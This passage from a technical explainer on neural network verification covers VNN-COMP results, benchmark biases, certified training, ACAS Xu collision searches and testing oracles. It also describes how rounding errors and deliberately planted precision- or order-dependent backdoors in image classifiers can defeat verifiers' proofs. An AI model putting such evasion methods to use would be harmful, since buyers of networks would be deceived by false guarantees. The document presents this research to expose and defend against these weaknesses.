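The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the instances and had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it had also won the year before. The two years' totals are not comparable, because the earlier edition had only 16 regular benchmarks and the competition does not yet have benchmarks designed to measure progress from one year to the next.

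The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software produced mainly by instructing an AI model. It combines most of the known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It came within 3% of the winner's score, and the organisers marked none of its answers as incorrect. This is good evidence that an AI coding tool can now produce a competitive verifier, at least when directed by experts such as Bak, who had already built the verifier nnenum. The result is weaker evidence that Vibecheck is sound, because the organisers can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

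### Why 94% does not describe networks in general

The instances are not a random sample of the networks in use or of the requirements engineers care about. The people who propose the benchmarks choose the instances, and many of them also enter tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and Bak helped propose three others.

Benchmark proposers often shrink or simplify a network until verifiers can handle it. One benchmark uses vision transformers, image classifiers built on the same kind of architecture as language models. Its proposers cut them to two or three layers and replaced a standard operation with one that is easier to verify. These networks classify only about 60% of the test images correctly. Another benchmark is based on YOLO, a widely used object detector, but with a much smaller network in place of its main part. A third concerns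 learned database indexes, which normally consist of several networks arranged in a tree. Verifiers could not easily analyze the switch from one network to the next, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead.

Benchmark proposers also filter the instances, which can raise or lower the share solved. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, named after a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they removed every case that basic CROWN could prove, which made the remaining set harder than a random one. For the vision transformers, they removed these easy proofs and also any case where an attack had found a counterexample. Of the 200 instances left, α,β-CROWN proved 123, while a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200. ACT's results may be correct, but the filtering removed most of the cases that could have exposed a mistake.

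The share of instances solved also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Almost a third of all instances come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and the winner solved all of those instances. Without that benchmark, the winner's share falls from 94% to 91%.

Finally, developers can see the benchmarks in advance and adjust their tools to them. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) tested verifiers as a user would run them, without adjustment, by checking robustness properties on 79 image classifiers. The tests took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. No verifier was best throughout, and the leading ones often solved different instances. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and another tool also did similarly well on one group of benchmarks, while each solved many instances that the other could not.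 An engineer with a new network may therefore need to try several verifiers, and cannot expect any of them to reach its competition score.

### What the properties require

The benchmarks do show which kinds of requirement people have managed to write as properties. The table lists eight of them, with α,β-CROWN's results.

| Component | Requirement | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Open |
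|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | correct advisory | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | physical limits | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Database and video-streaming functions | error bounds, monotonicity | 1–308 | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft-part lifetime | monotonicity, output ranges, robustness | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
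| Safety certificates for controllers | safety at every step | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | local robustness | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | local robustness | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | local robustness | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

**Physical limits.** The power-grid networks take the demand for electricity at different points of a grid and predict how to run the generators. Their predictions should meet physical and engineering requirements. The power flowing into each point must match the power flowing out, lines must not be overloaded, and generator output and voltage must stay within their limits. A proof shows that the worst violation stays below a set tolerance when demand varies around a known workable case. The proposers chose the tolerance and the size of the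 variation so that a simple attack would not find a counterexample, partly to make the problem suitable for a competition.

**Error bounds and monotonicity.** A learned index predicts where a database stores a record. The record's true position is known, so a property can require the prediction to fall within a set distance of it. A monotonicity property requires that a larger input never produce a smaller output. Writing one takes knowledge of which way the output should move, but not of the correct outputs. Collins Aerospace proposed properties of this kind for a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings, and α,β-CROWN refuted 17 of the 62 properties in that benchmark. In the extended track, four tools refuted all 50 instances of a new monotonicity benchmark for the ACAS Xu networks. These properties can be easy to write, but a network may not have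 been trained to meet them.

**Stability and safety of controllers.** Some properties of a single step have consequences for all later steps. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number, like its energy. If the controller makes this number fall at every step, the system settles towards its resting point. One benchmark tests this for a simulated quadrotor drone, and α,β-CROWN proved 68 of its 80 instances and refuted the other 12. The safety certificates in the table work similarly. A certificate network marks certain states as safe, and the verifier checks that these states obey the safety constraints and that the controller never takes the system out of them. Here P is the entire bounded state space, so the check isn't limited to a few chosen regions.

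These proofs depend on a model of how the system moves. In the quadrotor benchmark, that model is a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so that every part of the problem consists of linear operations and ReLUs. The proof holds for this approximation, and applying it to the drone requires separate evidence that the approximation is close enough to the drone's actual motion.

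**Local robustness** is the usual requirement for networks that process images. The input regions can be extremely small. A benchmark for indoor robots covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 instances. In the YOLO benchmark, a detector passes if at least one of its predicted boxes is still labelled as the same object after a slight change to the picture, even if the box is in the wrong place. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 such cases.

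Robustness is also the property that verifiers still most often fail to settle. Of the 209 regular instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve, 206 concern the robustness of networks that classify images or detect objects in them. When verifiers do reach a verdict, they often refute the property. On a benchmark of fully connected image classifiers, some trained normally and others trained for robustness, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 127 of 180 instances and proofs for 25. On binarised networks for recognising traffic signs, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, it found 36 counterexamples and no proofs.

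### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

VGG-16 has the most parameters of any network in the table, about 1,800 times as many as the larger vision transformer. α,β-CROWN still proved all 18 of its instances, while leaving 77 of the transformers' 200 open.

Much of the explanation is how much P lets the input vary. Some VGG-16 properties let every input value vary, but others let only a single pixel vary. When nearly all of the input is fixed, most ReLUs are likely to be stable and need no split. The transformer properties let all 3,072 input values change by 1/255 of the brightness range. Transformers also contain several kinds of nonlinear operation besides ReLUs, and a verifier has to bound each kind.

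Katz and colleagues measured the effect of the region's size by checking the robustness of one ACAS Xu network around a single input. They varied only δ, the largest allowed change to each input value.

| δ | Seconds to prove robustness |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 14,560 |

A tenfold increase in δ made the proof more than 2,000 times slower on the same 300 ReLUs. Around another input, Reluplex proved robustness for δ = 0.025 in ten minutes and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 in 24 seconds. Disproving a property can be much faster than proving one, because the search can stop at the first counterexample.

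The same function can also be easy or hard to verify depending on how the network computes it. The Relusplitter benchmark consists of networks from earlier competitions, rewritten to give the same outputs with fewer stable ReLUs. The time limit for the rewritten versions is three times as long. The two leading tools solved all 120 instances, but PyRAT solved only 94.

### Networks trained to be provable

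How easily a network can be verified depends heavily on how it computes its function, so developers can train it to be easier to verify. Certified training does this by including computed bounds, such as the interval bounds of the previous section, in the quantity that training minimises. Training then favours outputs that are correct and that a verifier can bound tightly.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers in this way for the 2026 competition. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, standard accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no allowed change alters the answer. The table gives the size of the allowed changes as a fraction of the full brightness range.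 TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

| Images | Allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
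| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Making a network provably robust lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training for changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowered the normal network's standard accuracy from 84% to 57%, and the verifier could still certify only about a third of the images. A network that misclassifies 43% of images is of little use in most systems, even if some of its correct classifications are provably robust.

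The proofs also take a lot of computation. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, using almost 35 days of computation without producing a result. For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 instances, deliberately including many that had been slow or had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck solved 33.

Timeouts can make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. For changes of 2/255, the normal CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 66%, compared with 60% for the wide network. But the verifier left 6.6% of images undecided for the normal network and 14.3% for the wide one. If the networks classified every undecided image correctly and robustly, the wide network would have the higher accuracy, 74.6% compared with 72.6%.

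## What can still go wrong after a proof?

A system can fail even though a verifier has proved a property of its network. The deployed network may compute slightly different numbers from those in the proof, or the verifier may have a bug. The property may concern a single run when the danger builds up over many runs, or the requirement may leave out the hazard.

### Rounding in the deployed network

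Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. Deployed networks almost always use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after every operation. In single precision (32 bits per number), 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0. In double precision (64 bits), which has room for the extra digit, it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in either format. A network adds up long lists of products, and different software libraries add them in different orders, so their results can differ.

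The resulting errors are usually tiny, but they can matter because a complete verifier can prove a property that holds by an equally tiny margin. Jia and Rinard exploited this to find counterexamples to properties that a verifier had reported as proved (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, 2020). They trained two small image classifiers to be robust, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10, and checked them with MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier. Their search has three steps.

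1. Take a test image around which the verifier has proved robustness, and darken it until the proof is about to fail. The search looks for two brightness factors less than 10^−7 apart, where the verifier proves robustness at one and not at the other.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change to this darkened image that leaves the original class with the smallest lead over the others. In exact arithmetic that lead is just above zero.
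3. Run the real implementation on the changed image. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10^−7 to small patches, and keep those that reduce the lead. Rounding errors fluctuate irregularly under such changes, so the computed lead can fall below zero.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset and five ways of running the network in the machine learning library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. The search succeeded in half of the 64 cases for the implementation that uses the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors. Many of the failed attempts never got close enough to the boundary, sometimes because the verifier ran out of time. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the computed lead was below 8.3 × 10^−7 at the start of the third step. In 18 of these, the network misclassified the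 image before any random changes.

These images are contrived, and a proof with a comfortable margin would still hold despite errors of this size. Incomplete verifiers tend to leave such a margin because their bounds are loose. CROWN proved robustness around 29 of the 32 original digit images but around none of the darkened ones, so there were no false proofs to find. Jia and Rinard then defeated CROWN with a network designed for the purpose. It contains a neuron that never switches on in exact arithmetic but comes so close that rounding can switch it on, which changes the predicted class. They found failing inputs for all five implementations. A designer can also multiply the final scores by 10^7 to make the tiny difference look ordinary.

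### Bounds on the exact output

A verifier can account for rounding in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues proved that this does not guarantee correct bounds for the deployed network, because its output is also rounded and can lie outside that interval.

One test case from Szász and colleagues is a sum of 512 ones, plus 2^53, minus 2^53. The exact answer is 512. A computer adding from left to right in double precision also gets 512, and a verifier that follows this order computes an interval containing only 512. But if the hardware starts with 2^53, each added 1 is lost to rounding, and the result is 0. Parallel processors may add numbers in an order that varies from one run to the next. The researchers therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact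 output, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network might produce.

To test existing tools, researchers planted backdoors in a digit classifier that is 98.11% accurate. Each backdoor contains a sum whose computed value depends on the precision or the order of addition. Certain values of the sum change the network's answers and lower its accuracy to 0.11%. The researchers ran the order-based backdoors in eight environments, which differed in software library, processor and the number of images processed at once. With the easiest backdoor, PyTorch on a graphics processor was 98.11% accurate when it processed images ten at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

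They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. A configuration detected a backdoor if it failed to certify any of the images.

| Backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition, easiest | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
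| Precision | whenever the precision matches | 0 of 10 |

The hardest backdoor never became active, so the verifiers' failure to find it had no practical effect in these environments. The precision result is more worrying, because a developer could easily verify a network in double precision and deploy it in single precision.

In both studies, someone deliberately constructed the image or the network. The risk is therefore greatest for a buyer who accepts a network from an untrusted source because a verifier has proved it robust. It is probably much smaller for developers who train their own networks and whose proofs leave margins far above the rounding error. Neither study measured how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks and images.

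A simple precaution against rounding errors is to prove slightly more than is needed, such as robustness to changes of 0.1 when the claim is only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because a network can amplify small errors. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would be enough only if the deployed network also used it, and they knew of no deep learning library that did.

A stronger remedy is to verify the calculation exactly as the deployed network performs it. Szász and colleagues showed that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if they follow its order of operations, precision and rounding rules. This requires an environment that always computes in the same order. An engineer would also have to repeat the proof after changing the library, the processor or even the batch size. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the orders that give the smallest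 and largest results, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

Developers can also build the network so that rounding errors cannot accumulate. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting its values to multiples of a fixed step that is more than twice the largest possible error. Each computed value then lies closer to the correct multiple than to any other, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. Binarised networks are an extreme case of this restriction.

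#### Counterexamples near the limit

Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by up to a small tolerance. For example, the earlier network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) outputs at most 3 for x between −1 and 1. The input x = 1.00005 gives 3.0001. This input is outside the permitted range, but a tolerance of 0.0001 would admit it, so a proof that the output never exceeds 3 and a supposed counterexample to it could both count as correct.

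Ladner and colleagues report a stricter rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must satisfy P exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program. If the output breaks Q exactly, the counterexample is accepted and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output only comes within 10^−4 of breaking Q, the tool that found the counterexample still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot be used against another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that their reference run also involves rounding, so a borderline verdict may depend on the software they chose.

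### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier is a large program and can give wrong answers even when its method is sound in theory. The 2026 competition marked answers from eight tools as incorrect.

| Tool | Incorrect answers | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
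| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The error count includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so most of the errors may not be false proofs. Agate's developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. The errors also cluster, with NeuralSAT making 86 of its 94 on the small sentence classifiers, where the penalties outweighed the points for the 963 instances it solved. The winner made only one error, but lost first place on one benchmark because of it.

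The count may also miss false proofs that no other tool refuted, so a low count can be weak evidence that a tool's proofs are sound. For example, SobolBox samples inputs, uses optimisation to look for the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers nevertheless credited it with 204 proofs, including 115 for the ACAS Xu networks, and marked only two of its answers as incorrect. SobolBox did not prove any of those 204 properties, though nearly all of them are probably true because other tools proved them too.

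Some developers build checks into their tools. ACT, for example, compares its computed bounds with sample runs of the network, and an output outside the bounds reveals an error. This check can catch bugs but cannot show that there are none. Running a second, differently coded verifier also helps, unless the two share a library or the same mistake.

#### Proof certificates

A proof certificate would let users check a proof without trusting the verifier that found it. The verifier writes down its reasoning in a form that a much smaller program can check. Such a certificate for the earlier two-ReLU example, where r = ReLU(x), s = ReLU(x − 0.5) and y = r − s, could prove y ≤ 0.6 with one split and two short sums:

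- **r is inactive.** Then r = 0. Since s ≥ 0, y is at most 0.
- **r is active.** Then r = x. Since s ≥ x − 0.5, y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, that each inequality follows from the definition of a ReLU, and that the sums are right. It doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or the inequalities, so a bug in the search cannot make it accept a false proof. In a larger network, the certificate gives the number to multiply each inequality by before adding them, much like the multipliers in β-CROWN. The certificate must also justify any limits l and u that the proof uses for individual neurons.

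The main drawback is the certificate's size, because it needs an entry for every case that remains at the end of branch and bound. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the faster splitting rule averaged about 208,000 branches per property, so a certificate for such a proof could have around 100,000 entries, each with multipliers for many neurons. The verifier has to store all of these entries during its search, and the checker has to redo the sums in exact or carefully rounded arithmetic, which is slower than ordinary floating point. The checker doesn't have to repeat the search, but in the worst case the number of entries still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

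Ladner and colleagues describe requiring tools to supply proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so in 2026 users still had to trust a tool's claim that no counterexample exists. Even with a certificate, the rounding problem would remain unless the certificate's inequalities described the arithmetic that the deployed network uses.

### From a single run to a whole flight

The ten ACAS Xu properties are open-loop, but a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. A closed-loop property covers this process. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the networks prevent collisions.

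They made several assumptions in the system's favour.

- The sensors are perfect.
- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The aircraft itself also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and at once.
- A weak turn is always 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

Real flights are less predictable, but a safe system should at least work under these conditions. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. The networks give a new advisory every second. "Collision" here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

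#### Rounding the state and searching backwards

Bak and Tran changed the system so that it rounds the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to a grid before it runs a network, a technique called state quantisation. All encounters within one grid cell then receive the same advisory, so running the network once gives the result for the whole cell, without any need to analyse the network's internals. The method works for a network of any size or design, provided it has few inputs. A grid over the thousands of pixels in a camera image would have far too many cells.

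They also searched backwards from collisions to avoid following every possible encounter forwards. They divided all collision states into 1,267,200 small sets, using a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, and searched backwards from each set.

1. Assume one of the five advisories was in force during the last second. Compute exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
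2. Run the networks on every grid cell that overlaps those earlier states. Which network applies depends on the advisory before that, so the search tries all five.
3. Discard the cells where the network would have given a different advisory, because the system could not have reached the collision from there in this way.
4. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, an encounter can start there and end in a collision. Otherwise, go back another second and repeat.

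If every set runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe. If the search finds a path to a collision, Bak and Tran replay it on the original system, without the grid. If the replay does not end in a collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They proved that this process eventually either shows that some rounded version is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

#### The collisions

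The search usually found a collision in less than a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors, and the original system also collided in the replays.

In one encounter, the aircraft is slow and the intruder is fast. The networks output a turn command as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft cannot get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this, though the networks would probably need retraining.

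In another encounter, which is harder to excuse, the intruder is catching up from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The networks turn the aircraft back into that path and cause a collision that would not have happened without them.

In a third case, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right", just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and its bearing value jumps from −π to π. The two values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a likely cause of the collision.

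Random simulation would have made the system look safer. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and found about 17 collisions per batch. When they also varied the time until the aircraft lost vertical separation, the average fell to 0.07 per batch, or one collision in about 21 million encounters. None of the simulated collisions in that setting involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

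#### What they could prove

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million sets. The proof covers the full range of positions, headings and intruder speeds, but 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise. When they lowered the speed range to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the original system again allowed a collision.

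The proof also covers only the rounded system. The original networks might give a different advisory somewhere inside a grid cell. Bak and Tran suggest putting the rounding step into the deployed system so that the proof applies to it, though this would make performance slightly worse. The networks are compressed versions of an early prototype, so the collisions do not show that any aircraft system in service is unsafe.

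#### Closed-loop tools in 2026

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards in time from a set of possible states. At each step, they bound the commands the network could output, then use the equations of motion to bound the next states. Each step starts from the previous step's bounds, so any looseness can accumulate, and a set that starts small may soon become too large to prove anything useful.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verifying systems that change over time, has a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The organisers describe what the tools can do without ranking them, and still call reasoning about networks inside physical systems a key challenge.

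Three of the benchmarks give an idea of the scale.

| System | Controller | Starting conditions | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with adaptive cruise control | 5 layers of 20 neurons | gap of 79 to 100, each car's speed known to within 0.2 | keep a safe distance for 5 seconds |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3 hidden layers | each of four values known to within 0.1 | stay within set limits for 20 seconds |
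| Simple model of a steered car | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | position known to within 0.05, heading to within 0.01 | reach a target region within 10 seconds |

A fourth benchmark, VerticalCAS, is related to ACAS Xu and gives the pilot instructions to climb or descend. It uses nine networks, each with three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. These controllers are far smaller than the image classifiers in VNN-COMP, and the starting ranges in the table are narrow.

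The four tools do not all analyse the same system. The benchmarks describe controllers that give a command at fixed intervals and hold it in between. The current version of immrax supports only controllers that react continuously, so it analyses a modified form of each benchmark. A proof about the modified benchmark would need a further argument to apply to the original.

### True theorems that miss the hazard

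The head-on property, which Reluplex proved for 42 networks, only forbids "clear of conflict". A network can satisfy it with any turn, including one towards danger. In the encounter where the intruder catches up from behind, the turn causes the collision. A requirement to turn could not have ruled out that collision, even if it had covered the encounter.

The same hazard can go unnoticed in an average. Engineers often judge collision-avoidance systems by simulating many encounters and comparing the number of collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

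One way to reduce the problem is to state the requirement in terms of the hazard. "The aircraft never collide" is easier to write than a list of correct advisories for every encounter, and Bak and Tran used it to find failures that the ten open-loop properties had not exposed. But a closed-loop requirement can still leave something out. Bak and Tran check for collisions only once per second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet in that time, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. The proof covers every starting position, so in a slightly shifted version of the same encounter, the aircraft might well be inside the zone during a check. But the requirement as written does not rule out a near miss between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous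 time by enlarging the sets of states.

The cruise-control benchmark has similar limits. The car ahead brakes with one fixed command, and the requirement covers only the next five seconds. A proof would not apply if that car braked harder, and it would not rule out a crash in the sixth second.

Engineers are more likely to notice a requirement that is too strict than one that is too weak. When a requirement is too strict, the verifier returns a counterexample, and whoever examines it may find that the network's behaviour is acceptable. Katz and colleagues discovered this way that one of their ten properties was wrong. A proof that the network meets a weak requirement gives engineers no reason to re-examine the requirement.

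## How does targeted testing search for failures?

Engineers can test a network that is too large to verify or whose job nobody can specify. They have to choose an oracle, which decides whether an output is wrong, and a way to pick the next input. These choices are largely independent, so engineers can often keep the oracle and change how they pick inputs.

Most of the methods below were developed in studies from 2017 and 2018. The networks in those studies are small and old by 2026 standards, so the failure counts do not show how often current networks fail.

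### Oracles that need no full specification

A search may produce thousands of new inputs, and most perception tasks have no formula that gives the right answer for them. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. People can judge some outputs, but this is slow and sometimes hard. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) note in *DeepXplore* that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program is malicious without running it. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), testers can instead use a written safety property, a relation between several runs, or a comparison between several programs.

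#### Disagreement between networks

The DeepXplore tool gives the same input to several networks trained for the same task. If one network labels a picture "face" and the others label it "car", at least one of them is wrong. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls this kind of comparison a pseudo-oracle. It can reveal a mistake even when the picture's correct label is unknown, but it does not identify which network is wrong.

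Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to test 15 networks, three for each of five tasks. It started from 2,000 ordinary inputs, called seeds, and altered them until the networks disagreed.

| Task | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 827 to 1,968 |
| Classifying photographs | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Steering a car from camera images | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 789 to 1,253 |
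| Detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000 |

In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a bend. When DeepXplore made the picture slightly darker, the network turned right, towards the guardrail.

This oracle misses any error that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought such errors unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently. However, their three steering networks were variants of one Nvidia design, trained on the same recordings. A situation missing from those recordings could cause the same error in all three.

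The method is also less effective when the networks are nearly identical. For a pair of digit classifiers whose training sets of 60,000 images differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the sets differed by 100 images, it took 616 steps on average, and when they differed by 10,000, it took 257.

Networks can disagree without any of them being wrong. A badly written digit may look like either a 4 or a 9, and two different steering angles may both be safe. Pei and colleagues labelled the new inputs for retraining by majority vote, so a network that was alone in getting the right answer would count as wrong.

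#### Relations between two runs

Metamorphic testing checks whether the output changes as it should when the input changes in a known way. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates this with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of some number x, but can still check that a program satisfies sin(−x) = −sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) = sin(x). If either equation fails, the program has a bug, but a program that satisfies both may still be wrong, since one that always returned 0 would pass.

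Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied the idea to networks that steer a car from camera images. Rain, fog, blur or a change in brightness should not change the steering angle much. Requiring exactly the same angle would produce many false alarms, because a car can drive safely at slightly different angles. A very loose limit would miss real errors. They settled on the condition

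(h − a)² ≤ λ · E.

Here h is the angle a human driver chose for the original picture, a is the network's angle for the altered picture, λ is a constant the tester chooses, and E is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures. The method therefore needs human labels only for the original pictures.

Tian and colleagues scaled the angles so that 1 stands for the car's maximum of 25 degrees. For a network with E = 0.06 on this scale, λ = 1 allows a deviation of about 6 degrees and λ = 4 allows about 12.

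They reported thousands of errors in three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving competition. The mean squared error was 0.41 on the altered pictures that broke the condition, compared with 0.035 on their originals. This gap shows that the deviations were large, but it is weak evidence that they were mistakes, because the condition selects pictures with large deviations and the human label describes the original scene.

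A picture's original label can be wrong once the picture is altered. If DeepTest rotates a picture by 30 degrees, for example, the correct steering angle may change. Tian and colleagues therefore reported errors only for kinds of change that left the network's average error close to its original value. But this filter can hide serious failures. If fog made a network fail on most pictures, its average error would rise, and the filter would discard the fog pictures along with the extreme rotations.

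The altered pictures also need to be realistic. Tian and colleagues made DeepTest's rain and fog with Photoshop filters. *DeepRoad* instead used generative neural networks to redraw a scene in different weather. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* says this gives better pictures than DeepTest's but requires training the image generator first. The oracle still depends on the new picture showing the same road. If the generator removes a lane marking or bends a kerb, a change in steering may be correct.

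For some changes, a tester can check every possible case. In *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, Pei and colleagues describe VeriVis, a tool that can check all rotations of a picture by up to five degrees. Pixel positions and brightness values are whole numbers, so the infinitely many angles produce only finitely many different pictures. The number of angles to check is at most the cube of the number of pixels. The guarantee covers one picture and one kind of change, but Pei and colleagues hope it will carry over to similar pictures.

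#### A rule for the whole system

A detector may have no usable specification even when the system around it has a simple one. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, recommends specifying the system first. For an emergency braking system, the rule could be that the car always stays more than a set distance from any obstacle. This rule doesn't refer to pixels or the network's output. A simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can check the rule automatically.

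This oracle misses any harm that the rule leaves out. A car that never moved would satisfy the rule, and so would a car that braked hard for every shadow, although the driver behind might crash into it. The oracle can also report a failure that the detector didn't cause. If an obstacle appears too close for any brake to stop in time, the collision breaks the rule even though the detector worked perfectly. If the simulator models the brakes or the camera badly, the failure may never happen on a road, so someone has to reproduce it outside the simulator to confirm that it is real.

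### Ways to guide the search

#### Following the gradient

A tester who has access to the weights can compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each input value would affect the output. Projected gradient descent uses the gradient to search for inputs that break a property. It began as an attack method, and *RobOT* (2021) lists it among the attacks that researchers also use to generate tests.

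Let L(x) be a number that rises as the output gets closer to breaking Q. For a classifier, L could be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The search repeats the update

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)) ).

Here ∇L is the gradient of L. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so each input value moves by the step size η or stays where it is. Π then moves the result to the nearest input that satisfies P. If P allows each pixel to change by at most 0.1, Π cuts any larger change back to 0.1. The update performs gradient ascent on L, despite the word "descent" in the method's name.

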